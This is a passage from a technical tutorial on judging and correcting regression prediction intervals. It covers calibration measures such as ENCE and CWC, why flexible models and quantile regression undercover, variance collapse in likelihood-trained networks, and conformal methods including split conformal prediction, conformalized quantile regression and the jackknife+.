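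| Error standard deviation | Stated standard deviation | 95% coverage | Mean width | Interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 3.92 | 4.68 | 0.564 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 88.3% | 3.14 | 5.14 | 0.570 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 98.6% | 4.90 | 5.09 | 0.572 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 95% | 4.31 | 5.14 | 0.621 |

The second and fourth models have the same interval score, yet one model's intervals miss the outcome more than twice as often as they should, while the other model is perfectly calibrated. The miscalibrated model even has a better CRPS, by 8%, because its predictions are more accurate. Understating the standard deviation by a fifth worsens its CRPS by only 1%.

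### Comparing predicted and observed errors

Average coverage can look right because narrow intervals in some cases offset wide ones in others. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, a 2019 paper, proposes a measure that looks for this. The 2019 paper calls it the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE). The analyst sorts the test cases by predicted standard deviation and divides them into B bins. Each bin then yields two numbers:

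- RMV, the square root of the mean predicted variance
- RMSE, the square root of the mean squared error.

If the model is right, the two should agree apart from chance. The measure is

ENCE = (1/B) Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV.

Suppose a model's predictions fall into two bins of equal size. In the first, the predicted error (RMV) is 4 and the actual error (RMSE) is 5, a relative gap of 0.25. In the second, the predicted error is 10 and the actual error is 8, a gap of 0.20. The ENCE is the average of these gaps, 0.225. If the errors are normal, 95% intervals cover 88.3% of the first bin and 98.6% of the second. Average coverage is 93.4%, which understates both problems. A plot of RMSE against RMV shows which bins are overconfident, but the ENCE does not, because it ignores the direction of each gap.

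*Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) motivates such a measure by noting that the error in an ordinary coverage plot can be zero even if the predicted distributions are statistically independent of the outcomes. But ENCE can also miss uninformative forecasts. If a model predicts the same standard deviation for every case and that value is right on average, the ENCE is zero in the long run, as the 2019 paper acknowledges. ENCE also ignores the shape of the errors, so the heavy-tailed example above would score zero.

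*Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) shows that for well-calibrated data, the ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins. With normal errors and m cases per bin, a perfect model has an expected ENCE of about 1/√(πm). For 1,000 cases, this is 0.056 with 10 bins and 0.113 with 40. A model that understated every standard deviation by a tenth would score about the same as the second value, given unlimited data. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses 15 bins for every method, so its ENCE values can be compared with one another but not with results from other bin counts. Pernot also finds that the ENCE is more sensitive to outlying errors than an alternative based on normalised residuals.

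### A comparison of 13 measures

To see whether such measures agree, Wibbeke and colleagues trained ensembles of five neural networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. They ranked the datasets by each of 13 measures and calculated the correlations between the rankings. On the real data, the measures formed two main groups. One contained the interval score, the CRPS and the root mean squared error, among others. The other contained ENCE and three measures based on coverage at several levels. Rankings from different groups had correlations between −0.27 and −0.54, so datasets that ranked higher by one kind of measure tended to rank lower by the other.

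This disagreement is less contradictory than it sounds, because the first group responds mainly to the size of the errors, and a dataset with large errors can still have well-calibrated intervals. The disagreement matters more when the measures are used to judge a change to one model. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the models for the 16 real datasets and counted only changes of more than 3%. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse.

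They then created predictions with known uncertainty and damaged them deliberately. In the hardest test, they multiplied the predictions by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the stated standard deviations by factors from 1.1 to 0.9. Over 100 repetitions, they counted how often each measure got worse by at least 3%. Averaged over the 16 datasets, the detection rates were:

| Measure | Detection rate |
|---|---|
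| Negative log-likelihood | over 99% |
| Coverage width-based criterion (CWC) | 97% |
| ENCE | 90% |
| Interval score | 51% |
| CRPS | 40% |

Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood is the loss for models that predict a mean and a standard deviation. Wibbeke and colleagues rejected it as a general measure because it hardly responded when they changed only the standard deviations. They called CWC the most reliable measure but recommended ENCE for practical use because it examines several bins and, in their view, has no settings to choose. Pernot's result shows that the number of bins is a setting, although Wibbeke and colleagues saw no substantial change when they repeated their analysis with 7 and 15 bins instead of 10. They also advised using at least 500 to 1,000 cases.

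The 3% threshold explains part of the result. One of the simpler tests multiplied every standard deviation by 0.9. For a normal model, this lowers the coverage of 95% intervals to 92.2%, but it raises the expected interval score by only 2.2% and the expected CRPS by 0.3%. Both changes are in the right direction but below the threshold, so both scores fail the test. ENCE is near zero for a calibrated model, so a small fault changes it by a large percentage.

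Some of the damaged predictions may also have been better than the originals. The researchers generated each prediction by adding noise to the true outcome. If the noise has standard deviation σ, multiplying the prediction by 0.9 changes its expected squared error from σ² to 0.81σ² + 0.01y², which is lower whenever the outcome y is within about 4.4σ of zero. In the hardest test, the root mean squared error never rose by as much as 3% on 9 of the 16 datasets. The benchmark is good evidence that ENCE responds strongly to wrong standard deviations, but weak evidence against the interval score and the CRPS.

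### Why CWC is a poor guide

CWC combines coverage and width in one number, and lower is better. Abbas Khosravi's group introduced it around 2010. Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training*, restate the original formula. With W for the mean width divided by the range of the outcomes and p̂ for observed coverage, it is

- CWC = W if p̂ ≥ 1 − α
- CWC = W × (1 + e^(η(1 − α − p̂))) if p̂ < 1 − α.

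The usual value of η is 50. If every interval has zero width, W is zero and so is the product, however large the penalty for low coverage. Zero is the best possible score, yet these intervals contain essentially no outcomes. Wibbeke and colleagues mention this minimum but still rank CWC among the most dependable measures. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, report that networks trained on a loss of this form occasionally produced zero-width intervals.

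The formula also jumps at the nominal level, so a single outcome can double the score. If 950 of 1,000 outcomes fall inside their 95% intervals, CWC equals W, but if 949 do, it is 2.05 times W.

Khosravi's group later added the penalty to W instead of multiplying by it, which removes the reward for zero width. Kabir and colleagues describe a further version without the jump. An example in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) shows that neither change makes the criterion proper. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, mostly near the ends, and the best central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, a width of 0.966. A forecaster could issue the full range from 0 to 1 in a random 90% of cases and the single point 0.5 in the rest. Coverage would still be 90%, but the average width would fall to 0.9, so CWC gives these useless intervals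 a better score. The later versions do too, because they add no penalty when coverage is at the nominal level. The expected interval score is 0.98 for the best interval and 1.65 for the random intervals.

In *Closure to the Discussion*, Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) responded by analysing how CWC had affected their earlier results and discussing alternatives. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists CWC among its measures but calls the interval score a closer fit. The interval score, used alongside coverage and mean width, is a safer way to judge intervals than CWC.

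### From symptom to likely fault

These patterns are meaningful only if there are enough independent test cases to rule out chance.

| Visible symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| U-shaped PIT histogram; low coverage at every level; similar numbers of misses above and below | Intervals too narrow, or predictions too high for some cases and too low for others |
| Humped histogram; high coverage at every level | Intervals too wide |
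| Histogram rises to the right; most misses above the intervals | Predictions too low |
| Histogram falls to the right; most misses below the intervals | Predictions too high |
| Coverage about right at 50% and 80% but low at 99%; extra outcomes only in the outermost bins | Predicted tails too thin, often because of rare large errors |
| Coverage high at 50%, about right at 95% and low at 99% | Standard deviation about right, but outcomes more sharply peaked and heavier-tailed than the model assumes |
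| Average coverage about right, but RMSE above RMV in some bins and below it in others | Interval widths do not follow the size of the errors |
| Flat histogram, but nearly the same interval for every case despite informative inputs | Model ignores useful information |

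## Why flexible models miss the stated level

A flexible model has many adjustable parameters relative to its number of training cases. It can learn patterns that a simpler model would miss, but it also fits some of the noise in the training outcomes. Its errors are therefore smaller on the training set than on new cases, so intervals based on the training errors are too narrow. In linear regression, a short calculation gives the size of this effect.

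### Overfitting in linear regression

Suppose an analyst predicts how far a drug will lower blood pressure from 200 patient characteristics, using least squares on 1,000 patients. Let n be the number of cases and p the number of parameters. The noise, which no model can predict, has a standard deviation σ of 10 mmHg, so its variance is 100. Fitting the model has two effects:

- **Training errors shrink.** Least squares chooses the parameters that make the squared training errors as small as possible, so it absorbs some of the noise. The mean squared training error is on average σ²(1 − p/n), which is 80 here.
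- **Errors on new cases grow.** The absorbed noise distorts the parameters, which adds an estimation error to every new prediction. Steinberger and Leeb (2016), in *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables*, show that the variance of this error approaches σ² (p/n)/(1 − p/n) as n and p grow together. Adding the noise gives a total of σ²/(1 − p/n), which is 125 here.

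The typical error is therefore 8.9 mmHg on the training set and 11.2 mmHg on new patients, a ratio of 1 − p/n, or 0.8. A naive 95% interval extends 1.96 typical training errors on each side of the prediction, which is only 1.96 × 0.8 = 1.57 standard deviations of the test error. If the noise is normal, the interval covers 88.3% of new outcomes.

| p/n | Coverage of the naive 95% interval | Coverage after dividing by n − p |
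|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 92.0% |
| 0.5 | 67.3% | 83.4% |

The last column shows a common correction, which divides the sum of squared training errors by n − p instead of n. This gives an unbiased estimate of the noise variance, but the interval still leaves out the estimation error. The usual formula, as *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) gives it, includes both:

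ŷ ± 1.96 σ̂ √(1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x).

Here ŷ is the prediction, σ̂ is the corrected noise estimate, X is the table of training inputs, and x is the inputs of the new case. The second term under the root is the estimation error relative to the noise. In the skin cancer example, where the only parameter was the mean, this term was 1/100. If the analyst also replaces 1.96 with the matching quantile of a Student t distribution, coverage is exactly 95% under the classical assumptions.

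The table assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the noise is normal, is independent of the inputs and has the same variance for every case. It also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, that n and p are both large with p smaller than n, and that the fitting procedure doesn't penalise large parameters. Steinberger and Leeb's formula also needs inputs built from independent variables without very heavy tails.

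A simple identity leads to the same ratio. If the analyst removes patient i, refits the model and predicts that patient's outcome, the new error equals the old one divided by 1 − hᵢ. The leverage hᵢ measures how strongly a patient's prediction depends on that patient's own outcome. Its average over the training set is exactly p/n, so a typical error grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25, when the model has not seen the patient.

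*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) describes this problem for regression methods in general, not only least squares. *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2018) states that intervals built from ordinary training errors are generally invalid when a model has many variables relative to the number of cases.

### Why quantile regression undercovers

Quantile regression estimates the limits directly, but its intervals can still contain the true value less often than stated. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that this happens even when the model is correct and there are many more cases than parameters.

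They study a single upper limit. In their notation, α is the level of the quantile rather than the miss rate, so α = 0.9 means that 90% of outcomes should fall below the limit. The d inputs are normally distributed, and the outcome is a linear function of them plus independent noise with a smooth density. A linear model learns the limit by minimising the pinball loss without any penalty. If n and d grow together and d/n stays small, coverage approaches approximately

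α − (α − 1/2) d/n.

This approximation is the same for every noise distribution that meets the conditions. In the paper's example, a 90% limit with ten training cases per input loses 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percentage points, of coverage, so it covers about 86%.

The same formula applies to lower limits by symmetry. For a 95% interval between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, each limit reduces coverage by 0.475 × d/n, so the interval loses about 0.95 × d/n in total. With ten cases per input, coverage would fall to roughly 85.5%, well below the 92.2% of the naive least-squares interval. Least squares did better because it correctly assumed the shape of the noise, whereas quantile regression estimates both limits from the few outcomes near them.

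An analyst can't see the shortfall on the training data. The fitted 90% limit passes exactly through some of the training outcomes, usually one for each parameter, and at least 90% of all training outcomes lie on or below it. The limit was not fitted to new outcomes, so a smaller share of them can fall on or below it.

The estimated upper limit is too low for some cases and too high for others, but the effects on coverage don't cancel. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is 0.5 too low for half of the cases and 0.5 too high for the rest. Coverage is 78.3% in the first group and 96.3% in the second, which averages 87.3% instead of 90%. The first group loses more coverage than the second gains because outcomes are denser just below the correct limit than just above it.

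Bai and colleagues separate errors in the intercept from errors in the other coefficients. An intercept error shifts the limit equally for every case and can lower or raise coverage, depending on the noise distribution. Errors in the other coefficients always lower coverage, at least when the quantile level is above 75%, the inputs are symmetric (not necessarily normal), and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. This loss of coverage grows with the squared size of the coefficient errors.

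When a model has far more inputs than training cases and the noise is symmetric, gradient descent produces a prediction limit that passes through every training outcome and covers about 50% of new ones, whatever level the analyst asked for.

### A test on real data

Bai and colleagues also trained a linear model and neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 512 units to predict upper 90% limits on six real datasets. They ran each experiment with eight random seeds, each with its own split into 80% training and 20% test data. The table shows average coverage on the test sets. MEPS is a survey of medical expenditure.

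| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs | Linear | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 512, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 1,599 | 100 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| Bike | 8,708 | 18 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Star | 1,728 | 39 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| MEPS 19 | 12,628 | 139 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| MEPS 20 | 14,032 | 139 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% | 89.6% |
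| MEPS 21 | 12,524 | 139 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |

The linear model's shortfall on the Community data is no larger than its variation between seeds, so it is weak evidence on its own. The networks' shortfalls are many times larger than their variation between seeds. The wider network covers less than the narrower one on every dataset, and the losses in coverage are greatest on the two smallest datasets. Asking for a higher level didn't help much. At a nominal 95% on the Community data, the linear model covered 93.8%, and the two networks covered 86.2% and 74.4%.

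For the last column, the researchers left the hidden layers at their random starting values and trained only the final layer. On the Community data, this cuts the trained parameters from over 300,000 to 513, and coverage recovers to 87.9%. The linear formula predicts only about 77% for 513 parameters and 1,599 cases. It assumes a small ratio of parameters to cases, normal inputs and a fully minimised loss, so a parameter count is at best a rough guide to how much coverage a network will lose.

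Another experiment tested whether a wrong model explained the undercoverage. With one of the MEPS training sets cut to ten or fewer cases per input, linear quantile regression undercovered about equally on the real outcomes and on artificial outcomes that followed a linear model exactly.

These 2021 results are for networks trained without calibration safeguards. The networks made 1,500 passes through the training data on a fixed schedule, and nobody corrected their prediction limits on held-out cases. The results show how far coverage can fall under these conditions, but not what a careful analyst should expect today. Some newer pretrained models come close to the nominal level without correction.

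### Why likelihood training shrinks the variance

Networks that predict a mean and a standard deviation can fail more severely, because their usual training loss, given in the first section, favours overconfident predictions once they have memorised a case. For a fixed error, the loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation σ equals the size of the error. If the error is 1, the best σ is 1 and the loss is 0.5. If the network fits the outcome to within 0.01, the best σ is 0.01 and the loss is −4.1. The loss has no lower bound as the error approaches zero, so training keeps shrinking σ towards zero. For a perfectly fitted case, the slope of the loss with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²), which gets steeper as σ shrinks.

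Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, point out that a single perfectly fitted case is enough to make the loss unstable. They also describe an opposite failure, in which the analyst penalises complexity in the predicted mean but hardly at all in the standard deviation. The network may then predict a nearly constant mean and memorise the size of each training error. Between these extremes, they found settings at which the predicted mean and standard deviation both followed the data without overfitting. A small change in the penalties can abruptly shift the network from one kind of behaviour to another.

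In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) measured the collapse on QM9, a dataset of small molecules. For one target, an orbital energy called HOMO, a network trained with the standard loss had an average negative log-likelihood of 281 on test cases. Multiplying all its predicted variances by a single factor, chosen on held-out data, lowered this to −1.94. An improvement this large implies that the root mean squared error was roughly 24 times the predicted level, although results varied widely between training runs. The predicted variances often ranked the cases correctly by uncertainty, and only their scale was wrong.

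The same correction made much less difference on tabular data. On the Year dataset, for example, the score improved only from 3.43 to 3.38. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that these networks stopped training before they had memorised the data. Variance collapse can be recognised by normalised residuals whose standard deviation is near 1 on the training set but far above 1 on the test set.

The likelihood loss can also harm the predictions themselves. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, show that it divides each case's influence on the mean by the predicted variance. If the network predicts a standard deviation ten times as large for one case as for another, an error of the same size counts only a hundredth as much. The network therefore learns little from cases that it predicts badly at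 first, and it continues to predict them badly. In one experiment, a network failed to fit a simple sine wave after ten million updates, although training on squared error found the best fit within 100,000. The sign of this fault is large errors with wide intervals in regions that another model predicts well, though average coverage can still look fine.

Researchers disagree about how common this second problem is. Jordahn and colleagues didn't observe it when they trained networks until the mean stopped improving and then rescaled the variances. They suspect that earlier reports came partly from stopping training when the likelihood on validation data was best, which can happen before the network has learned the mean.

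### Other causes of poor coverage

Even with the right noise variance, a model's intervals undercover if they ignore uncertainty about its parameters. In the blood pressure example, this alone reduces coverage to 92%. Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, simulated intervals built from an estimated mean and standard deviation and found the same problem, even with normal data and a large sample. Coverage is usually worst for unusual cases, where few training examples constrain the prediction. If the estimation error for a patient has the same variance as the noise, an interval of ±1.96σ covers only 83%. More training data reduces the problem.

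More data doesn't help if the model assumes the wrong distribution shape. After Jordahn and colleagues rescaled the variances of networks trained with the standard loss, average coverage over 13 prediction targets was 89.3% at the 80% level, 95.8% at the 95% level and 98.0% at the 99% level. Outcomes more sharply peaked and heavier-tailed than a normal distribution produce this pattern. A single scale factor can correct coverage at one level but not at every level.

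Interval limits are unstable when few observations fall in the tails. For n independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error is about 1.25/√n standard deviations for the estimated median, 2.7/√n for the 97.5% quantile and 4.9/√n for the 99.5% quantile. When this is the problem, refitting the model on another random split moves the outer limits a lot but hardly moves the median.

Tuning a model for point error can also damage its intervals. A network's predictions can keep improving after it has fitted every training outcome, while its stated variance collapses. An analyst who chooses the version with the lowest point error may therefore get badly calibrated intervals. The analyst can detect this problem when validation error and coverage both fall during training.

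Training for point predictions can also discard information about uncertainty. Jordahn and colleagues give an example in which one input determines the mean of the outcome and another determines its spread. A network trained only to predict the mean doesn't need the second input, so intervals based on its final layer have nearly constant widths even though the errors vary. In their experiments, the network's earlier layers often still contained this information, and using those layers to predict the variance improved the likelihood score for most targets.

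Finally, the data may change after training. Old errors then no longer represent new ones, so intervals can reach the stated coverage on a random test set but miss it on later cases.

### Is coverage as hard to achieve as accuracy?

Coverage and accuracy fail partly for the same reason. In linear regression, the estimation error that raises the typical error from 10 to 11.2 mmHg also makes the naive intervals too narrow. Kuleshov and colleagues similarly say that a model may not be flexible enough to give every interval the right probability, just as it may not be able to give every case the right label.

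But average coverage is much easier to repair. In the blood pressure example, the analyst only needs to make every naive interval 25% wider. If the errors are normally distributed, 200 held-out patients are enough to estimate the necessary width with a standard error of about 5%. An interval 5% too narrow covers 93.7%, and one 5% too wide covers 96.0%. By contrast, doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 patients reduces the typical error only from 11.2 to 10.5 mmHg, and no amount of data brings it below 10 mmHg.

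Taking the 200 held-out patients from the original 1,000 raises the typical error from 11.2 to 11.5 mmHg. Using leave-one-out errors instead avoids most of this increase, and Steinberger and Leeb prove that intervals based on them reach the nominal level in large samples, even when p grows in proportion to n. In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) extend the leave-one-out approach to the bias that Bai and colleagues found. Their methods correct the limits afterwards with few assumptions, and they found a way to calculate leave-one-out coverage with much less computation.

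Experiments with neural networks gave similar results. Jordahn and colleagues took networks that predicted only a mean and added 95% intervals based on a normal distribution, with a constant width for each target. Average coverage across the 13 targets was 90.6%. Setting the width by ranking the errors on the same held-out data raised it to 94.9% without changing the predictions.

Intervals repaired this way can still be less useful than others. At the 95% level, the ranked-error intervals placed about fifth of nine methods on average by interval score. The best method covered slightly too few outcomes (93.2%), but it adapted its interval widths to each case. The model's accuracy also limits how narrow a correct interval can be. Steinberger and Leeb show that more accurate predictions give shorter leave-one-out intervals for normal noise and many other noise distributions.

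Coverage can also be correct on average but differ greatly between patients. Suppose the analyst gives every patient the same corrected interval of ±21.9 mmHg, which covers 95% overall. Coverage is about 88% for a patient whose estimation error has the same variance as the noise, and about 97% for one whose estimation error has a twentieth of that variance. Correcting this requires knowing how the errors vary between patients, which takes much more data than estimating a single width.

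## Correcting intervals with held-out errors

In the blood pressure example, errors on held-out patients show how much to widen the naive intervals. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set interval limits by ranking such errors. It works with any model and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, according to Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, is split conformal prediction. The analyst fits the model only once:

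1. Split the available data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit the model on the training set and freeze it.
3. Compute the absolute error |y − ŷ| for every calibration case, where ŷ is the prediction.
4. Sort these errors and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this error q.
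5. For each new case, issue the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With 1,000 calibration patients and a 95% level, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 950.95, so k is 951. Suppose the 951st smallest error is 21.9 mmHg. A patient with a predicted fall of 30 mmHg then gets an interval from 8.1 to 51.9 mmHg.

### The ranking argument

To see why this works, add the error of a new case to the n calibration errors. If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, so are these n + 1 errors, because the same frozen model produced them all. Without ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than q, which means that its rank is at most k. Therefore

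P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1).

Rounding up makes the coverage probability at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With α = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration cases, it is 951/1001, or 95.005%. Ties among the held-out errors can only raise coverage.

The 1 in n + 1 stands for the new case, and it matters when calibration data are scarce. With 20 calibration errors, the formula selects the 20th smallest, which gives coverage of 20/21, or 95.2%. Using the 19th smallest, because 19 is 95% of 20, would give only 19/21, or 90.5%. With 19 errors, the formula also selects the largest. With 18, it selects the 19th smallest, which doesn't exist, so only an infinite interval keeps the guarantee. A finite 95% interval therefore requires at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99% interval requires at least 99.

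The guarantee holds for any model, any data distribution and any number of calibration cases, but it applies only to average coverage. To even out coverage across different kinds of patient, the corrections must vary by group or region. The guarantee also requires calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, so it can fail when conditions change. Some methods therefore keep correcting the intervals as outcomes arrive. The training cases may come from a different source, because the guarantee holds for any model that is fixed before calibration.

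The guarantee doesn't limit the width of the intervals either, so a poor model reaches the nominal level with wide ones. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that how useful the result is depends mainly on the score, the quantity that the analyst ranks. Here the score is the absolute error, but the ranking argument works for any score calculated for each case with a fixed formula.

### How many calibration cases

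The 95.005% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. The analyst has only one, and if its errors happen to be small, q will be too small for every future patient.

The same ranking gives the size of this effect. Let F(x) be the probability that a new error is no larger than x, so the true coverage of the finished intervals is F(q). If the cases are independent draws and the errors are continuous, applying F to the n calibration errors gives values that are uniform between 0 and 1, like the PIT values of a correct model. True coverage is the k-th smallest of these values, so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean c = k/(n + 1) and variance c(1 − c)/(n + 2).

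For 1,000 calibration cases at the 95% level, this is a Beta(951, 50) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of calibration cases.

| Calibration cases | Rank used | Standard deviation of true coverage | Middle 95% of calibration sets | Chance of true coverage below 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 4.8 points | 82.4% to 99.9% | 25% |
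| 100 | 96 | 2.1 points | 90.1% to 98.4% | 16% |
| 500 | 476 | 1.0 point | 92.9% to 96.7% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 0.7 points | 93.6% to 96.3% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,501 | 0.2 points | 94.6% to 95.4% | practically zero |

*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits this result to a 2012 paper by Vladimir Vovk. The usual guarantee fixes only the mean of the Beta distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, while the distribution's lower tail shows how often an analyst will draw a calibration set that gives low coverage. In simulations in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), the average guarantee was a good guide to the coverage of a single corrected model with 1,000 calibration cases, but with 100, coverage varied too much for the guarantee to be informative.

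An analyst who needs more certainty that coverage reaches 95% can use a higher rank. With rank 951 of 1,000, true coverage falls below 95% for about 48% of calibration sets, though usually only slightly. Rank 960 reduces that share to about 8%, raises average coverage to 95.9%, and makes the intervals about 4% wider for normally distributed errors.

Alternatively, the analyst can keep the usual rank and use the Beta distribution to choose the number of calibration cases, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes. With 400 cases, for example, there is about a 4% chance that true coverage is below 93%.

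### What to expect on a test set

Coverage measured on a separate test set varies because both the calibration set and the test set are random samples. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives the combined distribution, which is beta-binomial. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases, each set contributes a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, for a combined standard deviation of about 1.0 point. Measured coverage then falls between about 93.0% and 96.8% in 95% of attempts.

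An analyst who allowed only for the binomial error of the test set would find a significant deviation from 95% about one time in six, even with a flawless procedure. A larger test set doesn't remove the variation from calibration. With 100 calibration cases and a million test cases, the standard deviation of measured coverage would still be 2.1 points.

### Dividing the data

Every calibration case is one case fewer for training. In the blood pressure example, with 1,000 patients in all and 200 parameters, the linear regression formula gives these results:

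| Training patients | Calibration patients | Typical error on new patients | Standard deviation of true coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 11.5 mmHg | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 500 | 12.9 mmHg | 1.0 point |

The equal split makes coverage slightly more predictable but makes the intervals about 12% wider. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically by approximating the expected interval length and the split's effect on coverage error.

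Dewolf and colleagues also found in their experiments that using more of the data for training helped. When they moved from an equal split to 75% training and 25% calibration, intervals became 7% narrower on average and coverage did not change significantly. When they used the whole training set for both training and calibration, coverage dropped sharply for some models.

### Scaling the errors

Split conformal prediction with absolute errors gives every case the same width. If some outcomes are much noisier than others, the analyst can instead train a second model on the training set to predict the size of the error, σ̂(x). The score becomes

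|y − ŷ| / σ̂(x).

The analyst takes the score of rank k, calls it r, and reports the interval ŷ ± r σ̂(x). If r is 2.4, the interval is ±12 mmHg for a patient whose predicted error size σ̂(x) is 5 mmHg, and ±28.8 mmHg for a patient whose predicted error size is 12 mmHg.

Only the relative sizes of σ̂(x) matter. If every value is half what it should be, the scores double, r doubles and the interval is unchanged. The method therefore suits networks that rank cases correctly by uncertainty but underestimate its overall scale.

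Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe two weaknesses of this method. First, if the noise is constant, estimating σ̂(x) only adds random variation, and the intervals tend to be wider than those from plain absolute errors. Second, a flexible model may fit the training outcomes almost perfectly, and the second model then can't learn much from the training errors about where new errors will be large. The ranking step still restores average coverage, but the widths adapt poorly. Very small values of σ̂(x) can also make the scores unstable, so analysts often add a constant to it.

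### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues start from quantile regression instead, which already gives each case its own lower limit l(x) and upper limit u(x). They correct both limits with the score

E = max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)).

The size of the score is the distance from the outcome to the nearest limit of the interval. The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the interval and negative or zero if it lies inside.

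| Model's interval | Outcome | l − y | y − u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 mmHg | 18 | −13 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 to 20 mmHg | 23 | −18 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 to 12 mmHg | 7 | 1 | −5 | 1 |

The analyst sorts the calibration scores from smallest to largest, calls the kth score Q, and issues the interval from l(x) − Q to u(x) + Q. If the 951st of 1,000 scores is 1.5, an interval from 5 to 20 becomes 3.5 to 21.5, and one from 8 to 12 becomes 6.5 to 13.5. If the original intervals are too wide, Q is negative and the correction narrows them.

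The correction adds the same amount to every interval, so in this example it widens the long interval by 20% and the short one by 75%. How well the final widths vary with the noise still depends on the original quantile model.

Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets, aiming for 90% coverage and splitting each dataset at random 20 times. They divided the outcomes by their mean absolute value, so an interval width of 1 equals the average size of an outcome.

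| Model and correction | Mean width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, absolute errors | 2.24 | 89.99% |
| Random forest, scaled errors | 1.82 | 89.95% |
| Quantile forest, uncorrected | 2.23 | 92.62% |
| Quantile forest, corrected | 1.41 | 90.33% |
| Neural network, absolute errors | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Neural network, scaled errors | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 1.49 | 88.51% |
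| Quantile network, corrected | 1.40 | 90.05% |

All the conformal methods came close to 90% coverage, but their interval widths differed greatly. For the neural networks, conformalized quantile regression gave intervals 35% narrower than those based on absolute errors and 23% narrower than those based on scaled errors. It beat both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets.

The corrected quantile models had narrower intervals than the uncorrected ones, even though the uncorrected models had twice as much training data. For the forests, part of the gain came from tuning. Romano and colleagues used cross-validation to choose which quantiles the corrected forests estimated before calibration, while the uncorrected forests always estimated the 5% and 95% quantiles. This tuning doesn't affect the guarantee, because it uses only the training set.

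The single correction Q guarantees overall coverage but not an equal number of misses on each side. Using a separate correction for each limit controls the miss rate on each side but makes the intervals wider. For the neural networks, the mean width rose from 1.40 to 1.58, while coverage stayed about the same.

Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, compared the method by Romano and colleagues with another that also combines quantile regression with conformal prediction. The Romano method typically gave narrower intervals on simulated and real data.

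### Jackknife+ and CV+ for scarce data

With only a few hundred cases, the analyst can hardly spare any for a separate calibration set. The jackknife+ uses every case for both training and calibration:

1. For each case i, refit the model without it and record the leave-one-out error Rᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ(xᵢ)|.
2. For a new case x, compute the prediction ŷ₋ᵢ(x) of each of the n models. Subtract Rᵢ to get n lower values, and add Rᵢ to get n upper values.
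3. Use the lower value of rank ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, rounded down, as the lower limit, and the upper value of rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the upper limit.

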